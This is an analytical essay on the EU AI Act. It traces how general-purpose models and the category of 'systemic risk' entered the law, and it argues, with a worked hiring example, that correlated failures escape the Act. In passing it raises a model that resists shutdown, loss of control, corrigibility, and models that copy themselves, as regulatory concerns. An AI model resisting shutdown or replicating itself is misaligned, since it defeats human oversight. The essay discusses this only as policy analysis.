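Article 69 left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct, along with accessibility, stakeholder participation and the diversity of development teams. Its examples did not include effects on society and democracy. One of the eight high-risk areas was called "administration of justice and democratic processes", but it listed only systems that help judges.

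The Commission may have left out well-being partly because it is difficult to check in a single product. Gasparotti and Hoffmann had pointed out that the meaning of "societal well-being" was unclear. They asked whether software that interviews job applicants more fairly than people do would increase it if some human resources managers lost their jobs as a result. An inspector could not settle that question by testing the software. However, the Commission could have written a narrower duty, such as assessing whether a system could cause large-scale harm, and the HLEG's wording would have supported it.

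The gaps in the proposal are therefore poor evidence about the HLEG's list. The Commission removed the requirement that most plainly concerned society, and it considered dual use only for systems that were already high-risk. A law that applied all seven requirements might still have missed loss of control, but it would have covered more than the proposal did.

The requirements gained legal force. A provider would have to show that a high-risk system complied before selling it, and authorities could fine the provider or take the system off the market. The Commission also made the burden proportionate by exempting the great majority of systems from the requirements, which the HLEG had addressed to everyone who develops or uses AI.

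The method of assessment changed much less. As with the HLEG's checklist, a provider would examine one system at a time for a set of desirable properties, and for most uses in the annex it would not need an outside body. Nobody would have to examine what happens when thousands of compliant systems share the same weakness, or when a system has dangerous abilities unrelated to its intended use.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

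The European Commission continued to present its aim as trustworthy AI. In its impact assessment, it described "robust requirements that would give citizens the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions". The proposal sets a different legal test in Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risks acceptable.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford criticise this in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), arguing that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU uses a simplistic concept of trust and promises more than its law can deliver. People may trust a system more or less than it deserves, and a rule about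 acceptable risk does not correct that.

Hiring illustrates the difference. The provider of a tool that ranks applicants may decide that a small remaining risk of unfair rejection is acceptable, and the law may allow it to sell the tool. The applicants bear that risk but had no part in the decision, so they may reasonably distrust a tool that complies fully with the law. The same arrangement is harder to defend for severe risks to society, because one company would be judging what is acceptable for people who never chose to use its product.

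This is a good argument against the Commission's claim to create trust, but a weaker one for returning to the HLEG's list. The group, too, had described trustworthiness largely as a set of properties a system should have, and Metzinger had objected that only people can be trustworthy. A law on market access also needs a point at which a product passes or fails, and the concept of trust does not provide one.

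Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* defends the risk-based approach on practical grounds. It compares the four classes kept in the final Act of 2024 to a safety principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, regulators forbid intolerable risks and largely ignore trivial ones. Manufacturers must reduce the risks in between until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Teichmann argues that this concentrates regulators' limited resources on the uses that matter most. It also respects the principle of proportionality, under which EU laws may not go further than their aims require. The HLEG's list had no comparable way to set priorities, and a law that imposed the same requirements on a spam filter as on a welfare system would have been difficult to justify or enforce.

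Teichmann accepts that the Act sets no numerical limit on how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. A broader criticism is that the classes are not based on measured risk. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, though in the White Paper it cited studies that found gender and racial bias in the prediction of reoffending and in facial analysis. But its reasons for always treating recruitment as high-risk were the importance of jobs to individuals and existing EU equality law. These are good reasons to regulate hiring tools, but they are not an estimate of how often such tools cause harm, or how much, so the name "high-risk" suggests more measurement than took place.

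More measurement would have improved the list of uses, but it would not have added the most severe risks. In 2021 nobody had data to estimate how likely people were to lose control of a model, so a strict demand for evidence would have excluded that risk. The precautionary approach that the HLEG had recommended suited it better. Teichmann finds that approach in the Act mainly in the bans, which cover particular practices such as social scoring.

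### How intended purpose decides the class

Outside regulated products, a system's risk class depended mostly on its *intended purpose*, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose was the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Its brochure describes a tool for recruiters, and the annex lists systems for screening or filtering job applications, so the software is high-risk. The purpose also determines what the requirements mean for this product. The training data must suit the kind of applicants and the setting the company intends the tool for. The company must state how accurate the rankings are, and a recruiter must be able to overrule them. If the company sold nearly the same software for sorting customer complaints, these requirements would not apply.

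With this trigger, a company can usually tell before a sale which rules it has to follow, and an inspector can check the answer from documents. Its weakness is that the provider writes those documents. The proposal partly addressed this by treating anyone who changed the purpose of a high-risk system as its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. It was less clear about a customer who bought the complaints software and used it to rank applicants.

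The provider of a high-risk system had to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but such misuse did not make a system high-risk. The provider of software with a harmless declared purpose would therefore have no duty under Articles 9 to 15 to address its misuse, even if the software could be very useful to criminals.

A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme. Its developer might offer it for writing, translation, programming and any other use customers thought of. Because the model had no particular purpose, there was nothing to compare with the annex, and the requirements also lost much of their meaning. Nobody can say whether data are representative without knowing which people and situations they should represent, or whether a model is accurate enough without knowing its task.

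If another firm built a CV-screening tool on such a model, that firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and responsible for training data it had probably never seen. The European Commission had written in its White Paper that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk, and that developers may be best placed to deal with risks from the development phase. That principle would have justified duties for the model's developer, but the proposal contained none. The Council and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations.

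## How general-purpose models entered the Act, 2021 to 2024

Within months of the Commission's proposal, the governments of the member states considered general-purpose AI and initially decided to leave it out of the Act. The European Parliament later adopted a text that extended most of the HLEG's 2019 requirements to general-purpose models and gave their developers binding safety duties, without using the concept of systemic risk. That text is the best evidence of how the 2019 approach could have developed. By 2024, the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models and a new category of systemic risk.

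### The Council's drafts

The Commission had mentioned pre-trained models only in a recital of its proposal, where it asked their suppliers to cooperate with the firms that used them. Governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, whose presidency passes to another member state every six months. Kutterer (2024) traces the drafts through successive presidencies in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency brought it back in the first half of 2022, adding a title that extended some high-risk requirements to providers whose general-purpose systems served a high-risk use. The Czech presidency kept this extension in the Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022 but left the details to a later implementing act, which avoided an argument between governments whose views were diverging.

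In the Council's version, the duties still depended on how a model was meant to be used. Kutterer points out that providers could have avoided them by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. For example, a company could have forbidden its customers to screen job applicants with its model. The model's ability to help someone attack a power grid would not have triggered the duties, because only intended uses counted.

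OpenAI released ChatGPT only days before the Council settled its position, and by January 2023 the service had more than 100 million users. Parliament took another six months to settle its own position, which gave it more time to consider the new models. Their positions on general-purpose AI were far apart, but the timing may explain this as well as any difference of principle does.

### Parliament's general principles

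The European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. This is close to what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

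Under a new Article 4a, all operators (providers, deployers, importers and distributors) "shall make their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems or foundation models in line with six principles. Parliament took the names of all six almost unchanged from the HLEG, and cited the HLEG's guidelines directly in a recital on high-risk systems. The article omits only one of the HLEG's requirements, accountability. Parliament gave no reason, but it may have thought the rest of the law already settled who was responsible for what.

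Parliament defined human agency and oversight to mean that people must be able to control and oversee AI appropriately. Its principle on society includes monitoring the long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. This resembles the regular assessments that the HLEG had asked for without saying who should carry them out. Parliament's wording on safety was narrower than the HLEG's. It covered unintended harm and attempts to alter a system so that malicious people can use it unlawfully, while the HLEG had also included dual use, in which a system can be misused without being altered.

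Article 4a had little force of its own. Under its second paragraph, high-risk systems would meet the principles through the requirements for those systems, and foundation models would meet them through Articles 28 to 28b. All other systems could meet them through standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". A developer that complied with the specific articles would automatically have satisfied the principles. The main practical effect would have been on technical standards, because the Commission had to include the principles in its requests to the standards bodies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described the amendments as firmly centred on ethical principles and human rights. That is true of the language, but any real change for developers of models depended on Article 28b.

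### Duties for every foundation model

A provider had to comply with Article 28b before putting a foundation model on the market or into service, whether it sold the model separately, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Parliament did not pair the article's duties with individual principles, but most of the duties match one quite well.

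| Requirement of 2019 | Principle in Article 4a | Related duties in Article 28b |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI serves people, who can control and oversee it | Make the model predictable, interpretable and corrigible |
| Technical robustness and safety | Little unintended harm; resistance to tampering | Reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety; evaluate and secure the model |
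| Privacy and data governance | Respect for data protection law; data of good quality | Use only datasets under suitable governance |
| Transparency | Traceable, explainable AI; people know that they are dealing with it | Give documentation and instructions to firms that build on the model |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equal access; no unlawful bias | Examine the data sources for bias |
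| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all; attention to long-term effects | Reduce foreseeable risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law; save energy |
| Accountability | None | Run a quality management system, register the model, keep the documentation for ten years |

Providers of models for generative AI also had to make it clear that people were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

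The first and broadest duty in the article required a provider to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as involving independent experts. This duty is close to the one in Article 55 of the final Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the earlier duty had no threshold, and the risks did not have to be specific to the most advanced models.

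Parliament also used the word "corrigibility" but did not define it. In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down, though an engineer could have taken the word to mean only that errors should be easy to fix. Even so, it would have brought a developer closer to considering the risk of losing control of a model than anything in the HLEG's final list. The duty applied to the model's whole lifecycle.

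The European Parliament justified these duties mainly by the position of firms further down the value chain. In a recital, it cited these firms' lack of control over a foundation model's development, the resulting imbalance of power, and uncertainty about how the models would evolve. The duties would help, for example, a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model without having seen the training data. Another amendment would have required the model's provider to give such a firm the information and technical access it needed to comply. Parliament stated that none of this made foundation models "high-risk".

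It also loosened the link between high-risk status and intended purpose. When considering additions to the list of high-risk uses, the Commission would have had to take into account a system's general capabilities, independent of its purpose, as well as its autonomy and potential for misuse. But the list would still have consisted of areas and uses, so a model could not have become high-risk because of its capabilities alone.

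Parliament's text therefore dealt with much of the problem of who should bear the duties and what they should cover, by placing duties for the model on its developer during development. It was weaker on three other points. Providers had to document the risks they could not reduce, but Article 28b set no level of remaining risk at which they had to withhold the model. The article also did not require them to report serious incidents. Finally, the amendments exempted research, testing and development of AI systems before release, so a company could probably have postponed compliance for as long as it kept a model in-house.

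The duties were also the same for a small open-source project as for OpenAI, and this weakness had more influence on what happened next. In a recital, the European Parliament admitted that expertise in checking foundation models for conformity was lacking and that third-party auditing methods were still being developed. Small developers would have had the most difficulty complying with rules that even specialists did not yet know how to check.

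### Models or uses

The case for regulating general-purpose models began with the fact that they have no single intended purpose, so product safety law had nothing to check them against. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, made this argument and added that lists of uses were too static for models that learn new tasks and combine areas people regard as separate.

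The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, led an open letter to the same effect in April 2023. Its signatories wrote that the risks of general-purpose AI begin with the developer's choices of data and design, and that firms at the application stage cannot fix them. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which is roughly what the Council's text allowed. They were largely concerned with harms that had already occurred. People could support rules on models without believing in superintelligence or wanting a separate category for extreme risks.

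In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued instead that the law should focus on specific high-risk applications and mostly leave the pre-trained model alone, because a developer cannot manage the risks of every conceivable use. They accepted some minimum duties for all large generative models, however, and proposed extending the EU's content moderation rules to them. Their objection also applies to Article 28b, although the words "reasonably foreseeable" would have limited the risks a developer had to consider.

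Google (2023) went further in a lobbying paper that October, arguing that safety and the effect on fundamental rights depend on the application, so the Act should cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. This would have suited Google, which develops such models. But the argument is sound for some risks. For example, a model that harms nobody's rights when it drafts letters may harm them when a recruiter uses it to rank job applicants, so a rule should apply to the recruiter's use.

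The argument for regulating uses instead of models fails for attackers and for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a cyber-attack will not register as the deployer of a high-risk system, and a model that resists shutdown is a problem in any application. In both cases, only the developer can do much in advance. Whether to regulate models or uses therefore depends on the risk, and the final Act regulates both.

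### The negotiations of autumn 2023

Once Parliament had its position, it negotiated with the Council and the Commission in meetings called the trilogue. To address the main weakness of Article 28b, the negotiators considered a tiered approach, with lighter duties for most models and stricter ones for a few. There were several ideas about how to decide which models would face the stricter duties.

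*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, proposed that all providers identify risks, test their models and document the results, but that providers of "non-systemic foundation models" do so less rigorously. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, kept the Act's existing term, "high-risk". It predicted that the draft would kill European start-ups and open-source projects, and asked for a workable definition of the models that matter for global risks. Both proposals would have limited the heaviest duties to fewer companies, but neither shows that these companies were accountable for a different kind of risk.

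Google rejected tiers altogether. It called them a radical departure from the Act's risk-based approach and argued that thresholds based on size, users, computing power or data would not identify risk. It also complained that nobody had clearly defined the risks that foundation models were supposed to pose.

In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, while model developers regulated themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Part of the motive was probably to protect two young companies with their own foundation models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. With three of the largest member states opposed, Parliament had little chance of keeping Article 28b unchanged.

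The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, under the Spanish presidency. They made the rules for models binding and reserved the stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". According to Kutterer, they discussed compute thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25. The agreement only partly gave the three governments the codes they wanted, because the duties apply whether or not a provider signs one.

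Kutterer describes the result as a combination of Parliament's substance, the Council's structure and parts of two other EU laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 has general duties for all online platforms and additional ones for very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act similarly has general duties for all general-purpose models and additional ones for those with systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates companies that control access to digital markets, lets a company contest its designation, and the AI Act likewise lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Kutterer suggests that the negotiators may have included this option because they knew so little about the risks.

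She also disputes that the tier departed from the risk-based approach. Systemic risks by nature are not tied to one particular use, so in her account the move from "high" to "systemic" risk added a category and left the principle intact. Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act sorts models only into those that pose systemic risk and those that do not, whereas it sorts systems into several grades. He concludes that the Act gives up proportionality for models.

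Kutterer has the better argument on the principle, because stricter duties for the models that lawmakers considered more dangerous are proportionate in the ordinary sense, even with only two grades. But Google's point about measurement was never really answered. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission alone designates the models, using quite vague criteria that it can adapt over time. If a risk-based law measures risk poorly, it may still put the heaviest duties on the wrong models.

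### Where "systemic risk" came from

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than the failure of one bank. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the term's entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. After the 2008 financial crisis, an EU regulation defined it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. By then the term had spread beyond finance. Carey cites a 2003 OECD report that applied it to risks to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications.

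The DSA brought the term "systemic risk" into EU digital law. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess systemic risks in four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate and elections; and minors and public well-being. The DSA does not define systemic risk, and the risks it lists have little to do with one failure setting off another.

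The DSA was probably the direct model for the AI Act. Both laws have the same two layers and connect the term "systemic risk" with fundamental rights and society. The timing fits too, because the first very large platforms had to submit their systemic-risk assessments by the end of August 2023, a few weeks before the dispute over tiers. Kutterer thinks that this resemblance, time pressure and the lively debate about existential risk all probably contributed. The recital accompanying the December agreement supports her view. It listed effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content, much as the DSA does, along with easier access to weapons, problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models, none of which comes from the DSA.

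The published record does not show who proposed the term. Carey writes only that it entered the Act at a late stage. It does not appear in Article 28b, and neither the Council's 2022 text nor Parliament's had a separate tier for it. According to Kutterer, proposals by the Commission and the Spanish presidency guided the agreement, but the Commission's were not public when she wrote in January 2024. The Commission seems the more likely source because it had drafted the DSA and was supervising the largest platforms under it, but this is an inference from its role.

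Because the term "systemic risk" arrived late, the new category is only limited evidence of gaps in the earlier texts. The negotiators needed a way to limit the strict duties to a few companies, and they took a term that EU law already used for a few very large ones. They did not adopt it after finding that the HLEG's list or Article 28b could not cover weapons or loss of control. The broad duty in Article 28b would have covered both risks if they were reasonably foreseeable.

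### What remained of the list

The agreed text, which the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March, replaced the amendments of June 2023. It kept some of the duties in Article 28b for all general-purpose models, mainly those on documentation, information for firms that build on a model, and the summary of training content. The summary was no longer limited to copyrighted material. The duties on risk mitigation, evaluation and cybersecurity now applied only to models with systemic risk. For these models, the final Act is stricter than the June 2023 amendments in some respects, since it also requires providers to report serious incidents and protect the physical infrastructure.

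The final Act also dropped or weakened other duties in Parliament's text. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to use only datasets that it has examined for bias, or to make its model interpretable and corrigible. Providers no longer have to save energy, only to include information about energy use in the technical documentation. Below the threshold for systemic risk, they have no general duty to reduce foreseeable risks. A model just behind the frontier may be able to help with a cyber-attack almost as well as the leading ones, and Parliament's text would have required its developer to reduce that risk.

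The final Act did not keep Article 4a as a binding provision. Vague language cannot fully explain this, because Parliament's neighbouring article on AI literacy was also vague and became law. According to the European Parliament's summary of the final text, that article obliged providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff know enough about AI. Companies and governments perhaps found a general duty to follow ethical principles harder to accept than a duty to train staff, even when it was qualified in the same way.

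The HLEG's list moved to recital 27, where lawmakers recall that the group developed "seven non-binding ethical principles". The list again includes accountability, and lawmakers describe most of the principles in nearly the same words as Article 4a. They want codes of conduct to build on the principles, and encourage industry, researchers and standards bodies to take them into account. They also say the principles should be applied in the design and use of AI models "when possible".

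## What "systemic risk" means in the Act: severe hazards and correlated failures

In finance, where the term has a fairly settled meaning, a risk is systemic if many parts of a system could fail together. The negotiators of the AI Act adopted the term in 2023 but used it mainly for risks that come with very capable models. A risk can easily fit one meaning and not the other. A pathogen released with one chatbot's help is a severe hazard, even if no other model fails. If ten employers use tools that wrongly reject the same applicants, that is a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong in the same way at once, but the tools may all run on a mediocre model.

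### Systemic risk in finance and on platforms

Kaufman and Scott's 2003 definition of systemic risk, one of the most cited, covers the breakdown of an entire system, as evidenced by "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts" (quoted by Carey). A bank that collapses because of its own bad loans is mainly a problem for its customers, but the problem is systemic if most banks get into trouble in the same week.

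Banks can get into trouble together in two ways. In the bank runs of the 1930s, local failures triggered others across the financial system. But banks can also fail from a common cause, such as having all bought the same bad securities, even if none of them owes the others anything. The definition of systemic risk in the EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board covers both, since it does not specify how the disruption must arise.

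None of this depends on how sophisticated any one bank is. Hacker and colleagues (2026) therefore object that defining systemic risk only by the capabilities of single AI models contradicts decades of research that focused on how the parts of a system interact.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the term differently, for the four areas of risk that very large platforms and search engines must assess. It is concerned mainly with how many people a harm can reach, and the lawmakers emphasised "rapid and wide" spread in a recital. Hacker and colleagues describe this spread as horizontal, among users, whereas in the AI Act it is vertical, from a model into the products that firms build on it. The DSA also does not require a platform to be among the most advanced of its kind, so a search engine keeps its duties after a better one appears, as long as it keeps its users.

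### Impact on the market and spread along the value chain

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk in the ordinary way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To be systemic, a risk must also meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

One of them is a "significant impact on the Union market". On a narrow reading, this covers only economic damage. That would suit the Act's legal basis, the Union's power to harmonise rules for the internal market. But a model that spread lies about a minority would then count only if it also did economic harm. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights. They point out that under the definition the impact may be "due to" negative effects on rights or society, but admit that this wording is not conclusive, because there must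 still be an effect on the market. The DSA has the same legal basis and no such condition, so the lawmakers could have left it out.

The condition probably excludes few severe hazards. An attack on a power grid would disrupt the market however the condition is read, and the models' reach alone can also produce the impact.

Another condition, and the part of the definition closest to systemic risk in finance, is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". If a model has a fault, a hundred firms that build on it may pass the fault on to their customers. Severe hazards fit this condition less well, because someone who gets help with a pathogen may be using the developer's own chatbot, and a disease then spreads rather than a fault in a product. The Code of Practice still treats biological weapons as a systemic risk in every case. Its drafters presumably thought it enough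 that a dangerous capability can reach many users through many products.

### Three readings of "specific"

The definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and this condition narrows the category most. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it:

- *A new kind of risk.* Only the most advanced models pose this type of risk at all. Very little would qualify, because older models can also help with cyber-attacks or disinformation to some degree.
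- *A higher level of risk.* The type of risk may be old, but its probability and severity together are markedly greater with the most advanced models. For example, older models may give some help with biological weapons, and the risk becomes systemic if a frontier model gives an attacker much more.
- *A capability that advanced models have.* The risk only has to come from something that the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if many weaker models can do it too. Far more of the large-scale harms from AI would then qualify.

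Hacker and colleagues would prefer an open reading of this last kind, but they conclude that the law supports the reading based on a higher level of risk. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk, which treats risk as a matter of degree, and recital 110, where lawmakers state that systemic risks increase with model capabilities. The Act also measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text production were enough. The Code also describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as cyber offence.

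The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so it is unlikely to fine a provider over a risk that ordinary models pose to the same degree.

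This interpretation of the text is persuasive, but it has the odd result that a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not be systemic if older models are just as dangerous. Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are an example. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and others that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4. Both models are old now, but if better models hallucinate less, hallucination is hard to describe as specific to the best ones. Hacker and colleagues suggest one way round this. An advanced model may present false statements more convincingly, so that people act on them more often and the total harm grows even though errors become rarer. Whether that happens depends on the situation, and they consider this argument a "narrow road" at best.

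The comparison with weaker models also changes over time. Suppose a frontier model greatly improves an attacker's chances, and a year later free models can do the same. The danger to society has grown, but the definition, read literally, would no longer cover it because the frontier model no longer adds to what weaker models can do. This may still be a sensible limit on a company's duties, since making one developer remove an ability achieves little if attackers can get it elsewhere. But "systemic risk" is then a confusing name for a rule about what frontier developers can prevent.

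Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by the harm to society and separately state which models fall under Article 55, using thresholds such as compute, benchmark results or company size. This need not put more companies under the strict duties, but lawmakers would stop implying that weaker models cannot endanger society.

### Whether the category has enough content

Carey makes a more basic criticism, arguing that the Act turns uncertainty about AI into law instead of reducing it. Lawmakers did not know what the most capable models might do, and in his view they used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for what they did not know.

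He compares this to the EU's rules on fishing nets, which set mesh sizes to let small fish escape and preserve stocks. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large fish and leave the small ones to breed. Those rules at least rested on the science of their time, whereas the research on harm from the most advanced models is still unclear. Carey also objects that high-impact capabilities are defined by what the best existing models can do, so a developer cannot know the threshold in advance. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea of an empty formula, which leaves every decision open while giving the impression that something is happening.

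Carey argues that the Act leaves many decisions about systemic risk to providers, which evaluate their own models and assess the risks. Because providers have most of the expertise, he expects them to concentrate on risks they can measure and neglect harms to rights. Hacker and colleagues report related concerns from other scholars. Michele Loi, Matteo Fabbri and Andrea Ferrario argue that different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to reconcile them. Andrea Palumbo asks how much political discretion lawmakers have handed over, and to whom. He notes that financial supervisors work with more explicit mandates and indicators.

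The reply to Carey is that much of the category's content appears outside Article 3(65). The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an official copy of the final text, keeps the risks negotiators listed in December 2023, such as easier access to weapons, and includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful bias. It also lists factors that influence these risks, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

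The Code adds a procedure for identifying risks. According to a comparison of company safety policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories always include the four specified risks and follow a structured process to look for others, considering a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting. ALLAI (2025) adds that they must develop scenarios of how each risk could occur in the real world. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code also describes features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including speed, compounding effects and harm that is difficult to reverse.

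This largely answers the charge of emptiness. Carey was working from the third draft of the Code and concentrated on the thresholds, which by themselves do not show what could go wrong. A company with a frontier model can no longer claim it did not know that it should check whether the model could help with cyber-attacks.

His point about delegation is stronger. Recitals are not binding, the Code is voluntary, and the Commission's guidelines mostly explain which models and companies the rules cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must also identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and decide whether the level of risk is acceptable. For these other risks, the provider is the first to judge whether a harm is specific and significant enough to count. The category is therefore much better defined for severe hazards than for other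 risks.

One item in Recital 110 does resemble the financial sense, the risk that a single event sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, community or field of activity. This covers failures that cause one another, as in a bank run. It does not obviously cover failures that only share a cause, although the recital's "disruptions of critical sectors" might include some of them.

The term "systemic risk" can cover many kinds of harm if it is read broadly. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) started from the Act's definition and reviewed the literature. Their search found 1,781 documents. Three researchers screened the 1,452 that remained after duplicates were removed and kept 86. From these, the review identified 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories of it, ranging from control and discrimination to the concentration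 of power and harms to animals.

The list is broad partly because of how the researchers compiled it. They searched for "societal impact" and "existential risk" as well as "systemic risk", and used the Act's term for large-scale risks to society in general. This first version was a rapid review that included many documents without peer review, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. The list is a useful record of what scholars worry about, but it is not evidence that all 13 categories meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

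Correlated failure is not one of the 13 categories. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they use "systemic risk" differently from people in finance. They list "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models, among the sources of risk, along with dependence on particular providers and centralised platforms that many people use. It makes sense to treat a shared model as a source of risk rather than a harm, since sharing it harms nobody until the model makes a mistake. But a company that starts from a list of harms may overlook correlated failure. If it checks its model for discrimination, it will study the model's answers, and it has no particular reason to ask how many employers rely on them.

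### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues cover correlated failure more fully. They assess a risk by its scale, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether it is reversible, and how far it can cascade through a complex system. They distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise. The last column of the table compares these levels with the duties in the AI Act.

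| Level | How the risk arises | Example | Limits of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model, so one fault affects them all | A biased language model behind tools for hiring, lending and content moderation | Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk in the Act's sense |
| Several models | Separate models fail alike because their data or designs are similar | Trading models that react to a crisis in the same way | Each provider assesses only its own models |
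| Model and platform | A platform amplifies harmful behaviour or creates feedback loops | Recommendation algorithms that create echo chambers | For very large platforms, meeting DSA duties usually counts as meeting the matching AI Act duties |
| Model and institution | An institution builds AI into important decisions | Predictive policing that repeats past bias | The high-risk rules cover many of these uses, but one system at a time |

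The name "single model" is slightly misleading, because the danger comes from so many people depending on the model, which does not have to be powerful.

The trading example is closest to the original meaning of systemic risk. If many funds use models trained on similar data, they may all decide to sell on the same day. The price falls, which gives other funds a reason to sell, so a common cause starts a chain reaction. Uuk and colleagues found related concerns in the literature, including that AI could reinforce market trends and trade too fast for people to correct errors. Both papers describe possible mechanisms, but neither measures how often different financial firms' models act alike, so they do not establish how large the danger is.

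### Ten employers and one model

Hiring is a simpler case, because one employer's mistake does not cause another's. Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make errors independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten run on one shared model and treat an application identically, the chance is one in ten, because they all reject the same applicants.

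The table shows the cases in between for 100,000 qualified applicants who each apply to all ten employers, assuming that different models err independently.

| Models in use | Chance that all ten employers reject a qualified applicant | Expected number of people shut out | Expected wrongful rejections in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one per employer | 1 in 10 billion | Practically none | 100,000 |
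| Five, each used by two employers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Two, each used by five employers | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| One, used by all ten | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in every row because each employer wrongly rejects a tenth of its qualified applicants, whatever tools the others use. No employer would therefore notice a difference. With separate tools, about 65% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them get through at another employer. With one shared model, 90% are never wrongly rejected, and the other 10% are rejected at the first stage by every employer.

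Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that all ten tools wrongly reject the 1% of qualified applicants who have unusual careers, because their training data contained few such people. If each tool still rejects 10% of qualified applicants overall, it must reject one in eleven of the rest. These other rejections, which make up nine-tenths of each tool's errors, are still independent, so the chance of rejection by all ten is 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)^10, or almost exactly 1%. That is 100 million times the chance with fully independent tools.

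Real tools would fall between the extremes, because employers that share a model may still set different cut-off scores or look for different skills. To measure how correlated the errors are, a tester would have to run the same applications through several tools and compare whom each rejects. Testing one tool at a time would give only the 10% figure, which the provider could honestly report under the Act's article on accuracy. The duty to examine data for bias would help only if the rejected applicants shared a trait that the provider knew to look for.

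A shared model can sometimes be the better choice. If it wrongly rejected only 1% of qualified applicants, it would make a tenth as many mistakes as the separate tools, but it would shut that 1% out completely. Many applicants would be better off and a few much worse off. Employers would have good reason to choose the shared model, so correlated failures can develop without anyone being careless.

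### Whether the Act covers the shared model

If the ten tools run on a general-purpose model well behind the frontier, the Act's category of systemic risk would probably not cover the case. The exclusion of qualified people arguably affects their fundamental rights, and the fault spreads along the value chain as the definition describes. But the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a fairly weak model is causing it. The case is still much closer to the financial meaning of systemic risk than a biological weapon is. If the shared component is a narrow model that can only rank CVs, the rules on general-purpose models do not apply at all.

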